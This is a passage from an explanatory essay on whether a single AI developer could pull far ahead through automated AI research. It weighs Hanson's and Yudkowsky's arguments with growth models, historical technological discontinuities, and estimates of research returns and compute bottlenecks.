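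The leader's position is harder if its rivals pool their results. The amount of automated research a team can do is roughly its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its AI. A leader with a tenth of the world's research compute therefore needs AI nine times as efficient as its rivals' to match their combined research labour. In the two-team model at p = 1.5, the leader reaches that ratio a month and a half before the asymptote. But rivals that pooled their results wouldn't have stood still or followed the same path as the leader in the meantime.

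The law that Ord takes from the economics of innovation allows for this:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

C is compute, δ is a constant, and λ and β again stand for the help from extra research labour and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, p is again 1.5. With these values, if the leader begins three months ahead of nine rivals, each with as much compute as the leader, and the rivals start to pool everything, they catch up in about 11 days. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.2, to allow for duplicated work, they still catch up in about 25 days.

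An AI nine times as efficient as its rivals' is also not enough for the leader to hold its position against the pool. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the leader then does as much research as its rivals combined, but its remaining problems are harder, so its proportional growth rate is only a third of theirs. To keep the gap from shrinking, its AI would have to be 81 times as efficient. Hanson's demand for a big advantage at the start is therefore fully justified, even at p = 1.5, when rivals share everything with one another and nothing with the leader. Small leads can compound, but the rest of the world, acting as one team, makes a larger research effort that also compounds.

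Competitors might not pool their research so thoroughly. Kokotajlo thought a coalition to share AI research would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because so much depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also observed that a successful coalition is just another project that could end up dominant, but that possibility doesn't help a small team.

A tenth of the compute is a generous assumption for the small team in Hanson's story. In the discussion that Grace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget with a modest fraction of total world output. He did allow that if the world suddenly found that AI research capacity was the resource that mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% after the revaluation. He thought this not too likely,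 because the change would have to be both fast and unexpected. Investors who saw it coming would have bid up the price of that resource beforehand.

### How long each round of improvement takes

The most extreme results at p = 1.5 all come just before the asymptote. In Yudkowsky's example of a rival who is seven days behind, the gap becomes a thousandfold only five and a half hours before the formula goes to infinity. The smooth curve depends on the assumption that by then the leader can find improvements, build them into a new system and put that system to work many times within an hour.

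Ord's paper is about this assumption. Improvement comes in rounds, because an AI system has to produce a successor before the successor can do any research. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If it is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't reach infinity by any particular date. The same holds if generation times fall but never go below some minimum.

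To get an asymptote, generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers and each generation of their work doubles the computers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the infinite series is over within four years. If the nth generation instead took 1/n years, the times would still shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

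How quickly the rounds get shorter matters much more than the size of each improvement. Ord proves that if they shorten fast enough, it's enough for each round to add the same fixed amount, or even a slowly diminishing one, as long as the total has no upper bound. If they don't, no rate of improvement per round is enough.

Improving in discrete steps removes the infinite gap between two teams but may leave a very large one. Under the p = 1.5 law in monthly steps, each team adds one sixth of A^1.5 to its capability every month, and the rival is three steps behind. At month 12, where the smooth law has its asymptote, the leader is 3.8 times as capable as the rival. The ratio reaches about 12 at month 15 and about 500 at month 18. Monthly steps therefore delay the leader from pulling far ahead by some months but don't prevent it, as long as each step brings a larger proportional gain than the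 last.

Ord finds another course plausible, in which each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. Growth then speeds up only while rounds are getting shorter. They get shorter as AI takes over the work from people, until they run into some minimum, and after that growth is exponential again, just much faster than before. So a gap between two teams would widen during the transition and then stop widening. How wide it gets depends on how short the rounds become. If each one multiplies capability by 1.5, a three-month lead is worth this much once both teams have reached the given pace:

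| Generation time | Rounds in three months | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 | 1.5 |
| One month | 3 | 3.4 |
| One week | 13 | about 195 |

Most people would consider a gap of 195 "far better", and it requires no asymptote or difference in talent. It does require achieving a 50% improvement and putting it to use within a week, thirteen times in a row. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could produce that much improvement. An AI can redesign the software scaffolding around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train the model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades. Automation may cut all these times by a large factor, but each probably has some minimum. Because so much depends on generation times, he recommends requiring leading developers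 to report them, especially for training.

Growth of 1.5 times a week couldn't last long, because it would multiply capability more than a billionfold in a year. Ord lists several ceilings that an explosion might hit, including the best algorithms of the current kind, the best silicon chips, and a lack of training data in some domains. If rival teams face the same ceiling, the gap starts to close once the leader reaches it. Suppose both teams' AIs improve 1.5 times a week and the ceiling is a thousand times above the leader's present level. The leader reaches it in about 17 weeks, when it is still 195 times as capable as its rival. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each week, falling below ten after about seven weeks and closing after thirteen.

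## Judge whether one team could find a large enough advance

To pull ahead, a team that does a hundredth of the world's AI research needs a discovery that makes it far better at research than its size would suggest. A few months' head start isn't enough, especially if its rivals pool their results. Hanson described how such a discovery could happen in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post he wrote just after the 2011 Jane Street debate.

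The argument assumes that there are many powerful, undiscovered insights into the *architecture* of thinking, meaning the general design of a mind rather than its knowledge of particular subjects. People couldn't use these insights to think better themselves, because that would mean restructuring their brains. In the standard scenario, one team builds an AI around the first insight, and that AI finds the next ones more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams share their results. Once the AI is extremely good at thinking in general, it can learn the many specific facts and skills that the world depends on, and after a few weeks it knows more than everyone else combined. If the first insight is powerful enough, the AI might get there in a single step.

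### How large is large enough

If one of the hundred equal teams finds an insight that makes its research ten times as productive, it does 10 units of research while the others do 99 in total. If each team's chance of making the next discovery is proportional to the research it does, this team has about a 9% chance of making it. A second tenfold gain would bring the team to 100 units, and a third to 1,000. The chance that it makes every later discovery is about 4%. The table gives that chance for other cases.

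| Team's share of research before its first insight | Each insight multiplies productivity by 3 | By 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 8% | 48% | 92% |

Teams can keep competing after one team's run of discoveries is interrupted. If every team kept its discoveries secret and there were always more to find, some team would eventually get an unbroken run, even if each insight only tripled its productivity. But nobody would pull ahead if every team published its insights immediately, however large they were. So a small team's prospects depend on both how large the advances are and whether it can keep them secret. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent most of their 2011 debate on how large the advances would be.

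### Yudkowsky's reasons and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky gave six reasons for thinking that very powerful insights into mind design are still waiting.

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which psychologists describe as a common IQ factor. This suggests that something general about a brain can make it better at everything. Hanson replied that the correlation could arise because able people tend to have children with one another, because skill at one task helps with others, or because some overall feature of brain chemistry helps with every task. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have a design feature others lack.

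People also make many characteristic errors in reasoning, which a better design might remove. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much these errors hurt people in real decisions. Cheaper computing will allow more reliable minds, but that improvement wouldn't come from a new insight into architecture.

Yudkowsky's third reason was that humans completely dominate chimpanzees, their close relatives. He has pointed out elsewhere that a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought the main human advantage was culture, the ability to accumulate other people's insights. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges made it more useful. Culture brings little benefit until enough of it accumulates, and then it brings a great deal, so a modest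 difference in brains could have had an enormous effect.

A chimpanzee also couldn't work as a scientist in human society. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, though nobody has shown that their brains have a different architecture. Chimpanzees seem clever enough for some simpler jobs, but they don't do them because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders.

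Yudkowsky's next example was science, an invention that allowed progress in many fields at once and required no change in anyone's brain. Hanson thought science had needed enough people communicating with one another, and that earlier attempts had probably been too small.

Yudkowsky observed that researchers who aim at general AI focus on architecture and share little content. Hanson answered that these researchers are a small community, and that the vast majority of AI researchers collect and implement small insights. Academic incentives also favour work on architecture, since small local changes to a large project are hard to publish.

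Most of these replies explain the same fact differently, which weakens it as evidence but doesn't refute the conclusion. The comparison with chimpanzees matters most, because it is the only case in which a limited change in brains came before one group's dominance over another. If Hanson is right that culture explains this dominance, an AI would gain most from absorbing what people already know, and rival AIs could absorb the same material. If Yudkowsky is right, the first AI with the better design could have an advantage its rivals can't easily acquire.

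### Why Hanson thinks such insights are rare

Hanson's own case begins with research showing that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones before they are of much use. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would have an extraordinarily wide scope.

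Hanson also argued from the great transitions in human history. Whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, without immediately increasing it, and farming and industry later had the same effect. He inferred that the crucial change each time was a better way to spread innovations. An AI advance of that sort would help its inventor most when others adopted it too, so it would hardly favour a secretive team.

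His other three reasons came from AI itself. Older researchers told him that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, and came away thinking that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of facts for a computer to reason with, although Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast. And most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale, or when teams combined many small contributions, as IBM did with Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

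In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson added that believers often assume that society vastly underfunds innovation and that a few geniuses produce most research progress. He disputed both assumptions. If society neglected research that badly, a small team could make valuable discoveries that everyone else had missed. But fewer large discoveries should remain easy to find in a field where thousands of well-funded people are looking.

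### Many small insights, found quickly

An intelligence explosion might not need any big insights. A reader of Hanson's 2011 post suggested that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher might have 10 or 100 times as many insights a week as that person. Small improvements would then add up to a large advantage for whoever built that AI.

Yudkowsky had described a similar route in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post from the 2008 debate. In it, programmers with little fundamental understanding build an AI that is less clever than they are but much faster. Its improvements become self-sustaining, and it gains real insight into how intelligence works only after reaching the level of a very smart human. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky noted that programs keep reaching new combinations of cleverness and amount of search, and that none had yet set off an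 intelligence explosion. He therefore gave the next new combination much less than a 50% chance of doing so, but thought it much more likely that one would within a few decades.

An AI with 100H can do the work of a hundred of the best researchers. That is a lot for one small team, but not obviously more than an entire field can do. To outdo the field, the team would have to run many copies of the AI, and its compute limits how many it can run. Its rivals would also have to lack a comparable AI.

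Christiano doubts that one team would find a large enough advance. He expects AI to become useful for AI research gradually, alongside other work. Before any system can replace a good researcher, slightly worse systems will be doing much of the job, and many developers will have them. The first team to build an AI better than the best human researcher would then be competing with developers whose work those weaker systems had already sped up. Its advantage would be only the difference between its own AI and the next best.

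In a written discussion, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano seldom said how concrete cases fitted this view, and offered him the example of EfficientZero, a program that learns to play video games. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if it really needed only a third, a fifth or a tenth as many frames of play as the best earlier system to reach the same level. Another participant thought that one of its main ingredients was an obvious idea people had discussed since about 2018, and wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it. If so, large gains can come from ideas that many people have had and few have tested. A small team might then find one, but a rival that already knew the idea could soon catch up. Learning a game from less play is also a different ability from doing AI research.

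### One design or thousands of parts

In his 2014 reply to Bostrom, Hanson gave a more basic reason to doubt that any single insight would be enough. He uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks on average. In his account, the brain has many well-honed modules, each useful for some part of the work, and computers also do mental tasks by combining software modules. A system good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of these modules.

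To innovate better than the rest of the world across that range, a project would need better versions of most of those modules. Hanson thought this would take far more invention than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. He also didn't think a team could avoid the problem by specialising in learning itself, because it would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He compared believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

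In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky agreed that minds have many specialised parts, but he argued that each human ability depends on many parts working together, much as making a toaster depends on a whole economy. An economy that could make only toasters would be very strange, and he thought an AI that could do biology research at a human level but couldn't learn many other jobs would be just as strange. He therefore expected broad ability to arrive in one system instead of being spread over a population of specialists.

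Human evolution gives this some support, since our ancestors didn't need to do chemistry or write software, yet people can learn both. But a believer in modules can reply that modules are like saws and screwdrivers, each useful for many jobs. This reply somewhat weakens Hanson's conclusion, because if a moderate number of general tools is enough for most tasks, one project might be able to collect them all.

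### AlphaGo Zero and the systems that followed

In October 2017, Google's DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used two *neural networks*, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. One network suggested moves and the other judged positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, with no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from. It reached a superhuman level after playing against itself for three days, and it was stronger than any earlier version.

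Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to argue that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains, and that no laboratory could get far ahead because it would need components from a whole market of suppliers. DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge, simplified the program and produced a better player. Within two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any of the self-improvement he had emphasised in the debate. He acknowledged that AlphaGo isn't a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself.

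Hanson replied that he had never thought researchers had already found every simple and powerful tool. Computer science has long had methods that are superhuman at narrow jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so he saw no reason to think that the team with the next such tool would beat the whole world at everything. He said that measuring the complexity of the most capable broad systems would give better evidence.

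In his reply, he explains why a superhuman Go program isn't close to a general AI, but he doesn't address the fact that DeepMind improved performance by removing the large amount of specific knowledge that earlier programs for such games had relied on. If one better method can replace many specialised parts, counting the parts in today's systems will exaggerate how many a future system needs.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, come closer to the test Hanson asked for. They can do many kinds of tasks, and most use a fairly uniform design, the *transformer*, in which each piece of a text can use information from the others. This counts against the idea that broad ability requires thousands of separately engineered modules. Yudkowsky has since said that such systems generalise with less architectural complexity than even he expected.

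Yet these models also fit much of what Hanson wrote in 2011, when he predicted that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing resources. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, using enormous amounts of compute. The models acquire this content through training, a route Hanson hadn't stressed, instead of through modules from many suppliers. A single company can therefore give one system very broad knowledge, which makes a local explosion easier to imagine. But the cost of training makes it harder to imagine for a team that starts small.

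Later developments count against some of what each man said in the debate. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and that emulations of human brains were slightly more likely to come first, and Yudkowsky was right to reject both ideas. But Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Between 2012 and 2020, developers doubled the compute they spent on the largest training runs about every six months, and much of the progress depended on that growth. Researchers may have needed so much hardware only because they hadn't found the right algorithms, and the designs of the 2020s might have taken people a long way on the machines of 2008. But nobody has yet shown that a small team with little hardware can overtake the largest developers by finding better algorithms.

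It is harder to say who was right about the number of insights. Yudkowsky suggested that AI at the time was about ten important insights, or perhaps only one or two, away from human level. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described the step from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4 as hundreds of small improvements. A supporter of Yudkowsky could answer that the transformer was the important insight and the rest was engineering and compute. Yudkowsky and his opponent never agreed on how to count insights, so this history can seem to confirm either side's view.

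### How often technologies jump

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes mostly from a few big advances. *Lumpiness*, a wiki note on the term, quotes him as saying in 2018 that the main reason to expect relatively local progress would be if AI research were *unusually* lumpy. A team that finds a big advance might then jump well ahead. Hanson argued from the distribution of citations among research papers that there is no sign of unusual lumpiness in AI, where most progress comes from many small advances.

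According to the note, this inference is questionable because a few papers get a great many citations in ordinary fields too. A normal degree of lumpiness may be enough for a local explosion. Citations are also only a rough guide to the size of an advance, because they depend on how many people find a paper useful or fashionable. They can't measure an advance that a company keeps secret, which is the sort a local explosion would need.

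Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, drew a comparison with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to produce a monopolist in each industry and then merge the monopolists into a few firms that ran everything. The comparison is a useful warning that an advantage that compounds in theory may run into competitors and limits the theory leaves out. But Marx's monopolists didn't have a product that could do their research, so the analogy can't settle the question for AI.

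The note on lumpiness also suggests that performance could jump without any single large discovery. A team might need many small insights, most of which make hardly any difference until the last one is in place. Citation counts would not reveal this possibility.

Something like this happened with flight across the Atlantic. It is one of the cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study of 37 technological trends by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. The researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. A further 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear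 to make these remarkable. Five of the ten largest events show how much the causes can vary.

| Event | Change in the record | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | About four times the average speed of the fastest liners | Planes had been getting faster for years and finally had the range |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | From about 2 to about 4,500 times the effect of the same weight of TNT | New physics and a huge government project |
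| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Zero electrical resistance at over 90 kelvin, up from about 30 | A class of materials discovered the year before |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | A shell's height rose from about 1 mile to 25 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | One engineer's decision to build it |

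The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped without a sudden improvement in aircraft, because planes were already much faster than ships by the time they could fly the necessary distance of about 1,600 miles. AI could cross a similar threshold in research, for instance when a system becomes reliable enough to complete a whole project unaided. But several teams may be close to such a threshold at once. Several competitors were preparing to fly the Atlantic for a large prize from the *Daily Mail* when John Alcock and Arthur Brown became the first to make the crossing.

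Nuclear weapons come closest to fitting the insight argument. The advance was enormous, it gave its owner great power, and chain reactions need a critical mass, which is a natural threshold. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and was not the work of a small team. The superconductor discovery quickly led to others in similar materials, and the record temperature reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. That looks more like a whole field speeding up than one laboratory pulling ahead. The *Great Eastern* gained its builder very little. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

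These cases show that large jumps happen, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of one in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for examples of discontinuous progress, so its cases aren't a random sample of technologies. According to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the researchers started with technologies that someone had suggested might be discontinuous, then kept the strongest candidates. The same post counts 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies. If a third of the 12 survived closer study, about 4 in 50 technologies would have a big discontinuity, and even that estimate may be too high.

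The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. Against a straight or exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI progress is already accelerating in this way, some apparent jumps by one team will be part of a trend that every team is following.

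More importantly, AI Impacts compared each record with earlier records, whereas Hanson's condition compares a team with its rivals. An invention can be a century ahead of its trend and still be easy for rivals to copy.

### Whether a team can keep what it finds

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky expected differences between AI designs to limit sharing, even if nobody tried to hide anything. Hardly any program at the time could use what another had learned. A chess programmer could obtain a database of games, but not a ready-made understanding of them. Two AIs that formed their own ideas of an apple would in effect be thinking in different languages, even if they ran identical code. Yudkowsky expected sharing to become harder at first as AIs grew more sophisticated, and easier only once they were very capable.

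He thought the same barrier applied to improvements in code, although abstract insights would be easier to share, since an AI that understood the theory could rebuild an improvement for itself. But an AI that can do this can do AI research. So a community of AIs could trade improvements only if all of them reached that level before any one of them underwent an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky added in 2013 that a leading project might deliberately keep its results secret. It might do so to protect its advantage, as a hedge fund does, or because it fears the consequences, as the physicist Leo Szilard did when he held back the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Selling an ordinary improvement may earn more than hiding it, but an AI that could quickly turn a discovery into overwhelming power would have no reason to sell, because it could take more by waiting than any buyer could offer.

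This last argument holds only if the discovery is already very large and quick to exploit. If an improvement makes research only 5% more productive, or takes two years to build into a working system, the team still loses revenue by keeping it secret, as Hanson objected.

Hanson argues that AI systems would become more alike because new technologies usually take many forms at first, and then people settle on what works. That is largely what happened in AI. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and other companies built their own systems on it. The transformer was a large advance, but it gave Google no lasting monopoly on the design.

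The transformer was also partly a rearrangement of older ideas, as the researchers Hanson had listened to would have expected. Earlier networks already used *attention*, the mechanism that lets one part of a text draw on another, and the transformer's designers built nearly the whole network around it. So an advance can recombine familiar parts and still be a major improvement. That weakens Hanson's argument from the scarcity of really new architectures, but it also means competitors may already have most of the parts.

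Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about sharing learned content between models. Developers still retrain most large models and reuse little of what earlier ones learned. Researchers can sometimes combine two models by averaging the numbers inside them, but this generally works only if the models started from the same point and shared their early training. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some abilities without copying the internal representation.

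For Hanson's condition, the spread of methods matters more than the spread of learned content. A rival doesn't need to read the leader's model if it can learn the leader's training method and apply it to similar data with similar chips. Now that most developers use related designs, differences between architectures protect an advance much less than Yudkowsky expected. A team that wants to keep an advance to itself has to rely on secrecy, on being hard to imitate, or on equipment that others lack. Yudkowsky mentioned the last two when he wrote that if others couldn't reproduce AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips, which weren't generally available, or DeepMind's unusual skill at making existing ideas work. A small team might have such skill, but it is unlikely to have better access to chips than everyone else.

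An advance that met Hanson's condition would therefore have to be unlike most of the examples so far. It would have to make research many times more productive without needing more compute than a small team can get. The team's rivals would have to miss it, even though they were working with similar designs and knew that others were looking. And it would have to lead to the next advance before the secret got out. The historical evidence doesn't rule this out, and a very large insight would only need to stay secret briefly. But AlphaGo Zero and the transformer aren't examples, because both came from one of the world's richest companies, which published how they worked.

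## Judge whether one developer's research can feed on itself

A developer whose AI can do research may not need an advance as large as the transformer. Each ordinary improvement makes the AI a better researcher or lets the developer run more copies of it, and the AI then looks for the next improvement. The developer can do this most quickly by improving only the software and using the chips it already has.

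Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one developer could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce of about 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers now employ thousands of human researchers.

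This assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a much slower start in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The first such AI might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computing power needed to fall soon afterwards.

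A huge workforce would speed up research, but research might not keep accelerating. In their simplest example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting shorter. If it takes six papers instead, they need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

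### Two numbers that decide whether progress speeds up

The standard model replaces papers with two parameters, λ and β:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. As before, λ is how much extra research labour helps and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work or wait for results. At β = 0.4, each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve falls by about 24%.

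Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth exponent p is again 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

The table follows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

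| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.11 times |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 100 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 17 months |

The value of r shows whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, so the acceleration is about half as strong.

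Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where automation has already cut the doubling time to a month and r is 0.7. After that one-month doubling, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months even as progress slows. They estimate that efficiency now doubles about every six months, so the same improvement would take two and a half years at today's pace.

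### What past progress says about r

Nobody can yet measure r for automated research, so researchers estimate it from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort going into it grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of about 4, but they advise readers to be especially cautious about this estimate.

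They give more weight to estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimising under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
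| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to frontier AI, and even there the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and many improvements that developers make after a model's main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because developers made this progress with a growing supply of hardware, which they wouldn't have in a software-only explosion.

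Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third interval is entirely above 1. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

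However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists expect extra researchers to get in one another's way somewhat. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about three years when λ is 0.6. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore weaker evidence for a sudden explosion than for an eventual one.

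Chan and his co-authors also note that the transformer brings large gains at high levels of compute and small ones at low levels. If growing hardware made many software advances possible, past data would lead us to overestimate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fixed hardware

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a developer had millions of automated researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can largely replace experiments, for instance by designing them better and choosing more carefully which ones to run. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and a shortage of either holds it back.

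In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, so they could see how far the companies shifted from staff to compute. They analysed the data in two ways, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

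- In the baseline version, researchers need compute of any kind. σ comes out at 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.
- In the other version, researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, and these get more expensive as the models grow. σ comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

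We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

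The case of σ = 1, in which each input has a fixed weight, lies between the two results. According to a forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute a weight of two thirds cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. Automation multiplies only the labour, so with that weighting, software progress would accelerate by itself only if the returns to labour and compute together were above 3.

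A compute bottleneck may still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives an example where σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The speed-up wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and adding more researchers would no longer help.

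The bottleneck also affects who could get ahead. If a lack of experiments limits research, the developer with the most chips gains the most from automation, and a small team with an equally good AI soon runs out of ways to use it. If labour can replace experiments, a small team is better off, but it still needs chips to run its automated researchers.

### Other things that could slow the loop

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could be cut to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But this works only if each efficiency gain is large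 enough to make the next run both shorter and better.

Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose a system relies on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a hundred times as efficient makes the whole system only about twice as efficient, because the other process then uses nearly all the remaining compute. Progress then stalls until someone improves the second process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can only double in efficiency.

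AI might also improve quickly at AI research and slowly at everything else. AI researchers can check within hours whether a change makes training cheaper, whereas biologists may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment. A developer could then become far better than everyone else at improving its own AI without having a system that could run a company or win a war. That developer would meet Hanson's condition, but the later steps of his scenario would not necessarily follow.

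### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure the feedback in today's partly automated research. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

The first quantity is the return to research. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research inputs, which gives a return of about 1. The second is how much efficiency raises capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third, and the hardest to measure, is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and edit programs on their own), based on reports of how much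 AI speeds up engineers. Self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15% per point.

At 9% a point, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by about half. Research effort would have to double for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. So the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain itself, although the paper suggests it has been getting stronger.

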